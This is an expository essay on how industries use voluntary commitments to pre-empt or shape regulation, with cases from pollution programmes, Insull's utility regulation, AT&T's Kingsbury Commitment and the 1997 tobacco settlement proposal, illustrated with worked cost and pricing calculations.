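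Membership may also reflect other pressures, since states with many conservationists may have stricter inspectors, more demanding customers or neighbours who complain more about factories. American companies had also only just begun to report their toxic releases to the public, and embarrassment may have led some to reduce them. The data cover pollution, not legislation, so they cannot show whether the reductions stopped any state from passing a law.

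Innes and Sam (2008) found that firms were more likely to join 33/50, a voluntary programme for cutting toxic releases that the Environmental Protection Agency ran until 1995, in states with larger environmentalist constituencies. This supports the earlier result with evidence on individual firms, about which a state-wide average could mislead. But Innes and Sam list several reasons for a firm to volunteer besides deterring new laws, including avoiding boycotts, future liability and frequent inspections. Environmental groups can organise boycotts as well as lobby, so the finding does not show whether firms joined because they feared a new law or because they feared losing customers.

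Avoiding inspections is a different kind of benefit because a firm can gain it without changing anyone's opinion about new legislation. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe Mexico's Clean Industry Program, in which a company that obtains a certificate can in effect delay inspections and possible fines, although the law stays the same.

The link between threats and voluntary action therefore has reasonable support. In two sets of pollution data and in the drug makers' pledges of 1993, firms with more to fear took more voluntary action. None of this work assigned threats at random, and it is unknown how much of the 40% fall came from fear of regulation.

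### Whether members of Responsible Care cut pollution

Responsible Care, the chemical makers' programme, has become the standard case for testing whether firms keep such promises. According to a chapter published by the National Academies, when the American chemical association adopted it in the late 1980s, polls found that much of the public thought the industry had no self-control and took no responsibility for its operations. The oil, textile and paper associations started their own programmes between 1990 and 1994.

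The early programme had no sanctions for members who ignored its codes. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members performed worse than non-members. Lenox said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that some members might be polluting more than similar companies outside the programme. He said many members did next to nothing, which cancelled out the efforts of large companies such as DuPont. Free-riding would explain this, because a member shares in the industry's better reputation whether or not it spends anything on cleaner plants.

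A simple comparison of members with outsiders can mislead, however, because companies choose whether to join. If the dirtiest firms join because they most need a better reputation, members will look worse even when the programme helps them. If already clean firms join, the programme will look better than it is. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, corrects for this self-selection and measures each plant's pollution relative to its output. It also finds that members performed worse. The first result is therefore less likely to be due to the type of firm that joined, although any such correction depends on finding something that affects whether a company joins but does not otherwise affect its pollution.

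Later researchers objected that these findings described an older version of Responsible Care. The studies covered years only up to 2001, and from 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from independent auditors. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) compares the change in emissions at member plants after 2005 with the change at statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of fixed differences between the two groups, such as older factories or dirtier products. It isolates the effect of certification, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. It does not show whether the codes did any good before auditors checked them.

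A programme's measured effect can also depend on the outcome studied. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, studied accidents instead of emissions. The Bhopal disaster was an accident, so a programme created in response to it could make plants safer without reducing routine pollution.

The industry's own figures are less informative than any of these comparisons. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported a 2% increase in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, alongside a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting them. The 2025 edition reported a 6% reduction. The council did not compare its members with other companies, so a reader cannot tell whether the programme contributed to either change. It also did not always use the same measure, reporting a 45% cut in sulphur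 oxide emissions in 2024 and a 39% cut in emissions intensity in 2025.

Other voluntary programmes have better records. A government agency ran the 33/50 programme. Economists who followed its participants until 2013 estimated that they cut emissions by as much as 66% while it ran and by a further 20–30% afterwards. The participants also cut releases of toxic chemicals that the programme did not cover. Corporate promises to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions have also spread. In a sample of 1,972 large companies, the number with such a promise rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) concluded, more cautiously, that these promises were "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative", and formed part of a gradual change inside the companies.

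Some promises are hard to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used 30 indicators to score each of the 16 companies that signed the White House's 2023 AI commitments. This required 480 judgements, all based only on public information. A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence of it would look the same as one that had broken it.

The findings vary most on whether voluntary action delivers what firms promise, which it does in some programmes but not in others. Promises to restrain prices are hard to check because nobody sees the price the company would otherwise have charged.

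### Charity that follows committee seats

An offer can also work without changing public opinion, if it pleases the politicians who would write the rule. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, tested whether American companies use charity in this way. They collected data on the grants that 324 corporate foundations made between 1998 and 2014. For each company, they identified the issues it spent the most money lobbying on, the congressional committees that handled those issues, and those committees' members.

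The economists cite a $6,000 gift in 2010 from the Walmart Foundation to a charity named after Joe Baca, a California congressman. Baca sat on the House Financial Services Committee while Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over card fees. A single gift is weak evidence, so the economists examined how each foundation's giving in a congressional district changed when the district's representative joined or left committees that mattered to the company. This rules out many innocent explanations. For example, Bank of America gives to charities in New York partly because many of its employees live there, but that reason doesn't change when a representative joins or leaves a committee.

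When the number of relevant issues that a representative handled rose by 1%, the company's charitable giving in the district rose by 0.04% and contributions from its political action committee, the fund it uses to donate to candidates, rose by about 0.64%. When a representative left Congress, both kinds of giving to the district fell and later recovered, as one would expect if a new member starts with less influence. Non-profit organisations with a politician on the board were more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as others of similar size, sector and state.

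Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much corporate charity is political by comparing how strongly charity and political action committee (PAC) donations respond to committee seats. They assumed that all PAC money is political and that political charity would respond as strongly as PAC money does. The political share of charity is then the ratio of the two responses, 0.040 to 0.637, or 6.3%. American companies gave roughly $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the political part would be about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what their PACs gave to candidates.

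The 6.3% estimate is uncertain. Statistical error in the charity estimate alone gives a range of about 2% to 11%. The calculation also assumes that campaign money and political charity respond equally to a committee seat, which may be wrong. If campaign money responds twice as strongly, the share doubles to 12.6%. The data also leave out gifts that companies make directly rather than through a foundation, because the law does not require them to disclose the recipients, and a company that wanted to hide a favour would probably give that way.

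This is the strongest evidence that companies aim voluntary payments at people with power over them. It does not show what the companies received in return, as Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge, and they studied the effect on rule-making separately. Charity of this kind also differs from a public offer because the company never has to state what it wants. Voters who see a new youth centre in their district have no terms to accept or reject, and the politician who takes credit for it has no reason to explain why the company paid.

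## Electricity and telephone monopolies that asked to be regulated

Samuel Insull, head of the Chicago Edison Company and president of the National Electric Light Association, a trade body, publicly told the association on 7 June 1898 that electric companies should ask for regulation. Under his proposal, public bodies would set the companies' prices, and each company would have a monopoly in its territory. Most American states adopted a similar system within twenty years. Unlike the drug makers of 1993, Insull wanted a law, which he hoped would protect his industry from competitors, hostile city councils and public ownership.

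### City franchises in the 1890s

An electric company needed the city's permission to run its wires along public streets. The city gave it a franchise, a contract that typically lasted 20 to 50 years and set a maximum price and a minimum level of service. According to Troesken's *Regime Change and Corruption* (2006), the maximum seldom mattered because it was fixed in dollars while better technology and general deflation were pushing prices down. Cleveland's franchise of 1867 allowed a gas company to charge $3 per thousand cubic feet, but by the early 1870s the company was charging only $2. A city usually could not order a lower price, because courts held that only the state could regulate rates unless it had expressly given the city that power.

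Many councils therefore relied on competition and gave several companies franchises for the same streets. According to *The Origins of Political Electricity* (Bradley, 1996), a history by a free-market critic of utility regulation, about 45 firms had the legal right to supply electricity in Chicago in 1907. Insull's price there had fallen from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1897.

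It was less clear that competition could last. Gas companies, which sold lighting under the same kind of franchise, had a longer record. Rivals on Chicago's west side cut the price of gas from $2.25 to $1.00 in the late 1880s. Within a few years all the city's competing companies had merged, and rates rose by 25%. Troesken found the same sequence in Atlanta, Baltimore, New York and other large cities. Bemis, in *Municipal Monopolies* (1899), wrote that competition had always ended in open or tacit combination. He thought that left a choice between public regulation and public ownership, and most of his contributors leaned towards ownership.

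Public ownership was a realistic prospect. Cities already owned 53% of the country's waterworks in 1897. They owned just over 100 electricity systems in 1890 and 728 in 1900, although most of these were in small towns.

Franchises also gave councils a way to extract bribes, since a council could threaten to let in another supplier unless the existing one paid. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, report that there are many such stories. According to Bradley, Insull did not bribe politicians but relied on campaign contributions to all sides and small favours, such as helping people find jobs.

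### Insull's proposal

*The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints Insull's argument that competition makes electricity more expensive. He said that competition frightens investors, so competing companies have to pay high interest. When the companies eventually merge, they are left with duplicate equipment and expensive debt. Interest was by far the largest part of the cost of electricity, Insull said, so customers end up paying more. He therefore proposed an exclusive franchise, which he thought was the only way to get the best service at the lowest price. To protect the public, he wanted public control of all charges, "based on cost plus a reasonable profit". The more secure the company's position, the less it would pay to borrow and the less it would need to charge.

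He also argued against city-owned plants. He doubted that cities managed their existing affairs well enough to take on more. He thought a government that ran the business would be a poor check on it, since people could reform the management only by voting out the party in power.

The public was offered lower prices, but Insull's reasoning had a gap. Giberson points out in *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities* that Insull used the merits of private managers in a competitive market to argue for private managers with a protected monopoly. Bradley makes the related objection that if one company really could supply a city more cheaply than several, it could keep others out by charging less, without legal protection. The gas mergers partly answer this objection, because a company can also end competition by buying its competitors and then raising the price.

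McDonald (1958), in *Samuel Insull and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions*, takes a kinder view of Insull as a realist with an outstanding record of public service. If regulation failed, Insull preferred city ownership to competing franchises, which suggests that he feared competition most.

Most of Insull's colleagues disagreed with him in 1898. They disliked competition, but a commission with power over their rates seemed just as dangerous to them. By 1907 they had changed their minds. A committee under Insull warned the association that the public would demand city ownership unless regulation replaced competition, and the members adopted its report, accepting regulation as the lesser evil.

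Cities had meanwhile also gained power over prices. Between 1900 and 1909, according to Troesken, ten states, including California and Ohio, passed laws that let cities dictate rates once a franchise expired. *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation* (Troesken 1994) traces the regulation of gas prices in Chicago. In 1900 the city council ordered a cut from $1.00 to 75 cents, but a federal court blocked it because the city had no authority to set rates. The state legislature granted that authority in 1905, and the next year the price fell to 85 cents. In 1913 Illinois created a state commission, which took over control of rates. Troesken concludes that the evidence fits the view that gas companies lobbied for the commission to forestall hostile regulation by the city.

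Much of this fits the theory of preemption. The industry united behind an offer only when the threat became likely, and it then proposed a milder form of what it feared. The offer gave reformers who already wanted control of the companies a form of control that the companies could accept, and it did not need to persuade citizens to stay out of politics.

### How cost-of-service regulation works

Under the system that grew out of Insull's proposal, a commission works out how much money a company may collect each year:

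allowed revenue = operating costs + (rate of return × capital)

Operating costs include fuel, wages, taxes and depreciation. Capital is the value of the plants and wires that the company's investors have paid for. Suppose a company spends $4 million a year on operations and has $50 million of capital, and the commission allows an 8% return on that capital. The return is $4 million, so the company may collect $8 million a year. If it sells 100 million kilowatt-hours, the average price is 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

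Suppose investors insist on 8% because a competitor might take the company's customers, but would accept 6% if the law kept competitors out. With that protection, the return falls to $3 million and the price to 7 cents. The saving is large because capital makes up half of this company's costs. A grocer would save very little from cheaper borrowing, because a store that sells its whole stock many times a year needs little capital relative to its sales.

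The formula also protects investors from rising costs. If fuel costs rise by $1 million, the company can ask the commission to raise its allowed revenue by the same amount. The company then passes nearly all of the increase on to customers, who bear most of the risk for which investors would otherwise demand a higher return.

Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, tested Insull's claim using utility bonds from 1910 to 1919. Companies in states with regulation borrowed slightly more cheaply. If the required return in the example fell from 8% to 7.5%, the price would fall by only a quarter of a cent. The benefit Insull had promised was real, but probably too small to justify a monopoly by itself.

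The formula also lets a company earn more by getting the commission to accept a higher value for its capital. If the company in the example persuades the commission that its plants are worth $60 million, its revenue rises by $800,000 a year without any new equipment. Lyon and Wilson cite a 1979 study by the economist Gregg Jarrell, which found unusually high book values for utility assets in states with regulation.

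A generous rate of return also gives a company a reason to build too much. If it can raise money at 6% and earn 8%, each extra $1 million of plant brings in $20,000 a year more than it costs. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* sets out the main objection, from Paul Joskow, who thought commissions focused more on the price of electricity than on the return on capital. A company whose costs fall while its price stays the same may then keep the difference for years. When costs rise, it has to absorb the increase until its price goes up.

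### The first state commissions

Massachusetts had regulated electric companies since 1887, but other states copied a law that Wisconsin passed in 1907. In the same year, the National Civic Federation, whose members came from business, labour and universities, published a three-volume study that recommended legal monopoly under public regulation. Insull helped lead the study, and the economist John Commons, who worked on it with him, then drafted the Wisconsin law.

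Geddes's *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* (1992) lists the commission's main powers under the law. The commission could fix rates, control new capacity and the sale of securities, and convert old franchises into ones with no end date, which a city could terminate only by buying the company's assets. A new supplier first had to obtain a "certificate of public convenience and necessity", which made a franchise exclusive in practice. *Production and Distribution of Electric Energy* (1961) quotes a later statement of the rule, under which a commission could admit another supplier only if the existing company could not provide adequate service.

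New York also created a strong commission in 1907, and ten more followed in 1913 alone. By 1915, 33 states had one. The commissions were new, had a reputation for honesty and expertise, and at first gave companies little trouble. Insull noted that they approved about 90% of applications for rate increases in 1917, although wartime inflation would have justified many of the increases.

Technology was another reason to move control from the city to the state. Early generating stations could serve only a small area because direct current loses voltage over distance. Alternating current removed that limit, and plants grew. Lyon and Wilson calculate that by 1917 a plant of efficient size could supply about a third of an average state's population. A company with such a plant had customers in many cities and, under the old system, had to bargain with each city council separately.

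### Did customers or companies gain?

Economists have argued about these commissions since 1962, when George Stigler and Claire Friedland reported that companies with state regulation behaved much like those without it. Friedland later found that they had underestimated the effect on prices by a factor of about ten, though the corrected effect was still only marginally significant.

Electric companies outside state regulation still had city franchises and, in many places, competitors. In his 1978 article, *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, Jarrell compared states that adopted regulation early with those that adopted it late. If legislators had created commissions to rein in monopolies, the states with the highest prices should have acted first. Instead, in 1912 utilities in the states that were about to regulate had prices 46% lower than those in the later group,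 gross profits 38% lower and output 23% higher. Geddes reports that after regulation, average prices in the early states were 25% higher and average profits 40% higher. Jarrell concluded that the companies wanted regulation because competition under city franchises was hurting them.

The price increase was probably relative to other states. The national average price of electricity fell from 2.48 cents in 1912 to 1.97 cents in 1917, and Lyon and Wilson describe Jarrell's result as prices falling more slowly where states regulated. Some of the change may have happened without commissions, since unusually low prices tend to move back towards the average. If the low prices came from price wars, mergers might have ended them anyway, as they did for gas.

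Priest (1993), in *The Origins of Utility Regulation and the "Theories of Regulation" Debate*, questioned the idea that state commissions were a sharp break with the past. He read the old city franchises closely, found that they had much in common with regulation, and saw the commissions as continuing a bargain that cities and companies had already been working out. *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract* describes his view as an analogy with relational contracts, which set out how the parties will adjust terms as conditions change instead of fixing them all at the start. Cleveland's $3 limit on gas shows why a franchise of 20 or 50 years would need such adjustment.

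Higher prices might have been worth paying if regulation was a better contract. Once the company in the earlier example has built its plants, it would rather accept $4.5 million a year in revenue than close, because its operating costs are only $4 million. A council can therefore take nearly all of the $4 million that should go to investors, either by lowering rates or by demanding bribes. Economists call this money a quasi-rent. Investors who expect to lose it will not pay for the next plant. They may trust a state commission more, because it holds public hearings and deals with many companies, and so has more reason to protect its reputation.

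The opposing explanation is capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they supervise. Both theories predict higher prices, but a company that feels safer should build more plants, while one that uses its monopoly to raise prices will sell less and need fewer. Lyon and Wilson used this difference to test the theories on census figures for each state, collected every five years from 1902 to 1937. They measured how fast private companies added generating capacity, allowing for growth in cities and manufacturing, each state's existing capacity, and how heavily that capacity was used.

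Investment was lower under state regulation. In a state with average urban growth, regulation cut five-year capacity growth by 51 percentage points, while growth in states without regulation averaged 117%. The effect was strongest in fast-growing states. Without regulation, capacity in 1937 would have been an estimated 75% higher in the average regulated state and 195% higher in California, but only 2% higher in slow-growing New Hampshire.

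These long-run figures are rough because they compound an uncertain estimate over decades. The effect was not statistically significant in the simplest version of the test, and states chose when to regulate, which could bias the comparison. But the negative effect persisted in most other versions of the test. Output growth also slowed, so the companies were not simply getting more out of the plants they had.

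Hausman and Neufeld found higher output in states with regulation, which contradicts Lyon and Wilson's finding of slower growth. Studies of which states adopted regulation first also fit the contract theory better than the capture theory. Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, found that states adopted regulation sooner if they were short of capacity or if few homes had electricity. Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, found that protecting existing investment explained the pattern of adoption better than creating monopoly profits did.

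Lyon and Wilson suggest that legislators may have expected regulation to bring more investment and been disappointed. That would reconcile most of the findings, because studies of adoption show what people wanted from regulation, while studies of investment show its results. It would not explain why protecting companies from corrupt councils also required banning their competitors, a question raised in the blog post *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*. A state could have taken the power to set rates away from councils and still let new suppliers in.

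Insull's offer only partly succeeded, because the commissions did not remove the threat of public ownership. The number of city-owned systems rose to a peak of 3,083 in 1923. The continuing threat may have helped customers. *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity* compares prices in more than 15,000 markets and finds only a small difference between public and private suppliers in 1935, and almost none in 1940. It attributes this partly to a market for ownership, in which the possibility of a city takeover kept private prices down.

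### The holding companies and the act of 1935

Insull had doubts about his own success. He wondered aloud whether regulation "may not check enterprise and destroy individuality in management". In 1919, two years after he had praised the commissions' record on rate increases, he declared that state regulation in Illinois was in crisis. He feared that commissions would cut rates for the sake of cutting them.

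The industry's larger trouble came from holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies and which state laws barely covered. In the 1910s and 1920s, Insull and others used them to buy hundreds of local utilities, including many city-owned ones. By Bradley's count, about 1,210 city systems were sold or closed between 1923 and 1931. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled about three-quarters of the privately owned industry.

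Steady regulated profits were ideal to borrow against. For example, a local utility might have $100 million of plant that earns 7%. If it has borrowed $60 million at 5%, $4 million a year is left for the owners of its $40 million of shares. A holding company buys those shares with $24 million borrowed at 6% and $16 million from its own shareholders, who receive $2.56 million a year, or 16%. A second holding company buys the first in the same way, with $9.6 million of debt and $6.4 million of shares. Its shareholders earn 31%, and whoever controls those shares also controls the utility's $100 million of plant.

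If the utility's earnings then fall from 7% to 5%, it has only $2 million left after paying interest. The first holding company has $0.56 million left after paying its lenders, and the second owes slightly more interest than it receives.

State commissions could do little about these structures. They set the local utility's rates, but the parent company was often in another state. The parent could charge the utility for management and engineering, and the utility could recover those fees from customers as operating costs. In 1927 the Supreme Court also ruled that a state could not regulate the price of electricity sold wholesale across its border.

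Like many utilities, Insull's companies sold shares to their own customers, which gave households a reason to side with the company in disputes over rates. When Middle West Utilities, his main holding company, collapsed in 1932, many of those households lost their savings. Insull left for Europe, returned in 1934 to stand trial for fraud, and was acquitted. By then the customers who had been his political allies supported stricter laws.

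Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935, over fierce opposition from the industry. Holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the new federal regulator of financial markets. The act confined most of them to a single connected system in one region and allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above a local utility. Another part of the same legislation gave a federal commission control over the price of wholesale electricity sold across state lines. The Supreme Court upheld the break-up provisions in 1946, and Congress repealed the act in 2005.

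The act left the local utilities' exclusive territories in place, so Insull's bargain outlasted his companies, but it limited the financial structures that could be built on that bargain. The industry had little ground to object in principle, since it had argued for decades that a monopoly needed public supervision.

The commissions became a serious constraint only in the 1970s. Geddes explains that until then costs were falling, so companies seldom had to ask for higher rates and often earned more than their cost of capital. Then fuel and borrowing became much more expensive. Consumer groups organised against rate increases, and commissions refused some that the companies' costs would have justified. Commissions also began "prudence reviews", in which they could exclude all or part of a new plant from the capital on which a company earned a return. By 1981 utilities were earning almost four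 percentage points less on their shareholders' money than they paid on new debt. Investors had supported the arrangement because it covered their costs, but by then it failed to do so when they most needed it. The same commissions must now decide who pays for the grid expansion that data centres require.

### AT&T and the Kingsbury Commitment

AT&T, the parent of the Bell telephone companies, struck a similar bargain, but more of it was with the federal government. After Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, and by 1907 they ran about half of the country's telephones. Most could not connect to Bell's network, so a shop might need two telephones to hear from all its customers.

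Under Theodore Vail, who became its president in 1907, AT&T bought independent telephone companies and in 1909 took control of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company. Vail told shareholders that he would accept public control of rates if it was fair and left a reasonable return. From 1908 AT&T advertised "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". At first "universal" mainly meant that every subscriber could reach every other through one network, and the promise of a telephone in every home came later.

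In 1913 the Justice Department sued AT&T under the antitrust laws over its purchases in the Pacific Northwest, while the head of the Post Office was calling for government ownership of the telephone network. On 19 December Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, sent the Attorney General a letter that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. In it, AT&T promised to sell its stake in Western Union, let independent telephone companies use its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors without official approval.

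The terms required AT&T to give up less than they seemed to. AT&T kept the companies it had already bought and the only national long-distance network. Independents could use that network for a fee, but AT&T did not have to connect local calls between competing exchanges. In 1917 the government allowed AT&T to buy competitors if it sold as many telephones as it acquired. Bell and the independents could then trade territory until each was the only provider in some towns.

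The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 went further and exempted telephone mergers from the antitrust laws if the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, approved them. The commission approved nearly all of AT&T's requests. The act helped to end the competition that the letter had promised to preserve less than eight years earlier. By Bradley's count, the number of states regulating telephone companies rose from ten in 1909 to more than forty in 1917. State commissions set local rates, and from 1934 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) supervised long-distance rates.

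Regulators used the system to keep household service cheap, partly by letting AT&T charge more for long-distance calls. About 35% of American homes had a telephone in 1920 and 93% in 1980, although rising incomes and better technology would have spread telephones under almost any arrangement. Cheap local service also gave regulators a reason to protect the monopoly that paid for it. Until 1968 the FCC let AT&T stop customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its network.

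The Justice Department sued again in 1949, and AT&T settled in 1956 by agreeing to stay out of unregulated businesses. To settle a third suit, filed in 1974, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. They became seven regional firms, and AT&T kept long-distance service and manufacturing. The regional firms had local monopolies until Congress opened local service to competition in 1996.

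## Tobacco: the 1997 proposal and the 1998 settlement

Like Insull, the largest American cigarette companies eventually asked lawmakers to regulate them. On 20 June 1997 they agreed on a plan with most of the state attorneys general and a group of trial lawyers. The companies would pay a projected $368.5 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and accept federal control of their products. In return, Congress would shield them from most lawsuits. The Senate made the plan much harsher, then abandoned it in 1998. That November the companies signed a smaller deal with 46 states, and they still make payments under it every April.

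### Lawsuits the companies could not outlast

Four companies sold about 98% of American cigarettes in 1997, and Philip Morris alone sold almost half. In *The Tobacco Deal*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) put the industry's operating profits at $7.9 billion, or 38% of its revenue.

For decades the companies had protected those profits by refusing to settle. Smokers sued them between 1954 and 1965 and again between 1983 and 1992. The companies spent millions fighting each case and won, which showed other smokers and their lawyers that a claim would probably cost more than it brought in. The health warnings on every pack since the mid-1960s also helped, because the companies could argue that smokers had known the risk.

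From 1994 the tobacco companies faced opponents with more money and better arguments than before. That March, 65 law firms sued on behalf of smokers across the country, arguing that the companies had failed to warn people that cigarettes were addictive. Each firm promised $100,000 a year towards the costs. A federal appeals court threw out the case as unwieldy in 1996, but by then the lawyers were ready to file class actions state by state.

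State governments sued too, to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The companies could not easily blame the claimant, as they could when a smoker sued. A 1994 Florida law let the state prove its losses with statistics about a whole group of patients. The law also let courts divide the damages among companies by market share, so the state did not have to show which brand had harmed which patient.

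Evidence against the companies was also getting out. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, stole about 4,000 pages of documents from Brown & Williamson, and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, posted them on the web in July 1995. The documents indicated that the companies had hidden what they knew about the effects of smoking. In 1996 Liggett, the smallest of the five main companies and close to bankruptcy, settled with five states on easy terms. It conceded that smoking was dangerous and agreed to hand over documents that would damage its competitors.

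The same year, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes because of the nicotine in them. The companies challenged this in court, but if they lost, the FDA could control the contents and marketing of their product.

By the end of 1997 Philip Morris was defending 530 cases, up from 230 a year earlier. Investors feared that juries could eventually bankrupt the industry. Bulow and Klemperer estimated the market value of R.J. Reynolds's American cigarette business in March 1997 by subtracting the value of its food and foreign cigarette businesses from that of the whole group. That left about $1 billion for a business that earned $1.5 billion before tax that year. An expensive offer could therefore still make shareholders richer if it removed the lawsuits.

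### What the companies offered and what they wanted

Most of the $368.5 billion would come from a charge on each pack of cigarettes, which would start at 35 cents, reach 62 cents after five years and then rise with inflation. The companies would also pay a $10 billion lump sum. They would stop using cartoons and human figures, such as Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man, in their advertising, and give up billboards, branded clothing and sports sponsorship. They would accept the FDA's authority, although for at least twelve years the agency could reduce the nicotine in cigarettes but not eliminate it.

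In return, the companies wanted Congress to end the state suits, ban class actions and abolish punitive damages for past conduct. Smokers could still sue individually, but the companies would pay no more than $5 billion a year in judgments. They would deduct 80% of those payments from what they owed the government, so the judgments would add at most $1 billion a year to their costs.

This arrangement would have given governments a reason to want the companies to win in court, since public funds would have covered four-fifths of each verdict. It would also have made settling attractive to the companies. Bulow and Klemperer noted that settling a suit for $1 million would cost a company only $200,000, less than the $250,000 it might spend on winning.

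The proposal needed an act of Congress because the attorneys general could drop their own suits but could not take away other people's right to sue or make companies outside the deal pay the charge. Any company that refused to join would have had to put 150% of the equivalent payments into escrow, an account it could not touch, for 35 years. The companies also wanted an exemption from antitrust law, as the drug makers had wanted in 1993, because they were in effect agreeing to raise prices together.

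Bulow and Klemperer found that the companies' shares of the lump sum followed their stock market values. Under the split later written into the Senate's bill, Philip Morris would have paid 68%, although it had sold only 23% of the tobacco since 1950, and R.J. Reynolds would have paid 7% after selling 31%. A payment for past harm would have fallen most heavily on the companies that had sold the most cigarettes in earlier decades. The split by market value suggests that the negotiators were instead dividing the cost of insurance against bankruptcy.

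### Why a 62-cent charge cost the companies so little

In 1997 a pack of cigarettes sold for about $1.90. Of that, 56 cents went to state and federal taxes, 47 cents to wholesalers and shops, and 87 cents to the manufacturer, including 33 cents of profit. Americans bought about 24 billion packs a year. Economists estimated that a 1% price increase would reduce sales by about 0.4% (a price elasticity of demand of −0.4).

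If each company adds the full 62 cents to its price, the price rises 33% to $2.52 and sales fall about 13% to 20.9 billion packs. The charge on those packs raises $12.9 billion a year. The companies still earn 33 cents on every pack they sell, so they lose only the profit on the 3.1 billion packs they no longer sell, about $1 billion. Bulow and Klemperer, who rounded the starting price up to $2.00, reached the same totals of about $13 billion and $1 billion.

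Smokers pay nearly all of the $13 billion a year. The companies could not have paid that much from their profits, which totaled less than $8 billion.

The result depends on the pass-through, which the table varies while holding the other figures constant.

| Pass-through | Price per pack | Packs sold | Money raised | Change in company profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.46 | 21.2 billion | $13.1 billion | −$2.2 billion |
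| 100% | $2.52 | 20.9 billion | $12.9 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| 110% | $2.58 | 20.6 billion | $12.7 billion | +$0.1 billion |

Companies profit from a charge if they can raise their prices by slightly more than its amount. It was reasonable to guess that the companies would pass on the full charge, since research on state cigarette taxes had found that shops usually raised prices by slightly more than the tax. While they waited for Congress, the companies also passed on the cost of their settlements with individual states. The wholesale price of a premium pack rose from $1.00 in March 1997 to $1.25 in August 1998.

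A charge on every company reduces an industry's profits little if the industry has been selling below its most profitable price. Bulow and Klemperer calculated that a monopolist would have charged at least $4.34 a pack. Competition kept the price far lower, because a company that raised its price alone would lose customers to the others. The charge made all the companies raise their prices at once. If they had agreed privately on the same increase, they would have broken antitrust law.

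*Competition and the Financial Impact of the Proposed Tobacco Settlement* (1997), a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report for members of Congress, examined this problem. The companies could have used an antitrust exemption to raise prices by more than the charge and keep most of the difference. In testimony to Congress, the FTC estimated that manufacturers would receive about two-thirds of any extra revenue from closer coordination.

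Bulow and Klemperer designed a charge under which each company would pay $1.10 a pack, except on a number of packs equal to 10% of its earlier sales. The industry's profits would rise by about $1 billion a year, and the government would collect more than under the 1997 plan.

The $10 billion lump sum was the most expensive part of the offer relative to the money it raised, because the companies could not pass it on to smokers through higher prices. It would therefore have cost them roughly as much as the $358.5 billion in charges.

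All the negotiating parties had a reason to prefer a tax on smokers that was not called a tax. Attorneys general could announce that they had made the companies pay for past harm. Lawyers who were paid a share of the damages could more easily claim a share of "settlement payments" than of a tax. Bulow and Klemperer called the deal "a superb example of a win-win deal", in which only the smokers lost.

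Those smokers tended to be poor. Congressional tax analysts estimated that a later and larger version of the charge would raise federal taxes by about 45% for people with incomes below $10,000 and hardly at all for those above $200,000. Public-health advocates could reply that the higher price would lead some smokers to quit, and that poorer smokers would gain most from quitting.

Bulow and Klemperer thought the plan would cost the companies perhaps 40% of what their American business would have been worth without any lawsuits, counting the charge, the lump sum and up to $1 billion a year for remaining lawsuits. But the stock market already valued that business at much less.

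### How the McCain bill grew and died

Most public-health groups had refused to take part in the 1997 talks, and the negotiators had left out the leaders of Congress, so the people who could change the plan had made no promises about it. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the plan into a bill, which the committee approved on 1 April 1998.

The bill required the industry to pay $14.4 billion in its first year and $23.6 billion in its fifth, or about $1.10 a pack, compared with 62 cents in the original plan. For those years, companies would divide a fixed total by market share instead of paying a set charge on each pack. This made a large difference to profits. When the total is fixed, a company that persuades someone to smoke an extra pack also reduces the charge on every other pack, so each company has a reason to keep its price down. In an industry of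 four equal companies, the price would rise by only 82.5 cents, and the other 27.5 cents would come out of a profit of 33 cents a pack.

Antismoking groups persuaded senators to remove the companies' benefits as well. The bill as introduced no longer banned class actions or punitive damages. It did limit claims to the companies' American tobacco assets, which would have protected Philip Morris's food and beer businesses, but antismoking groups objected to that too. By the time the Senate finished amending the bill, almost all the legal protection was gone.

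The penalties for missing targets on youth smoking also grew. The 1997 plan had included a penalty of up to 8 cents a pack if youth smoking did not fall by 35% in ten years, and a company that followed the rules could escape most of it. Under the bill, the penalty could reach 28 cents a pack, and a company might also owe $1,000 for each young smoker above a target. Other groups obtained favours. Liggett, for example, would have paid nothing on sales of up to 3% of the market, an exemption worth as much as $630 million a year to a company whose market value had been about $100 million.

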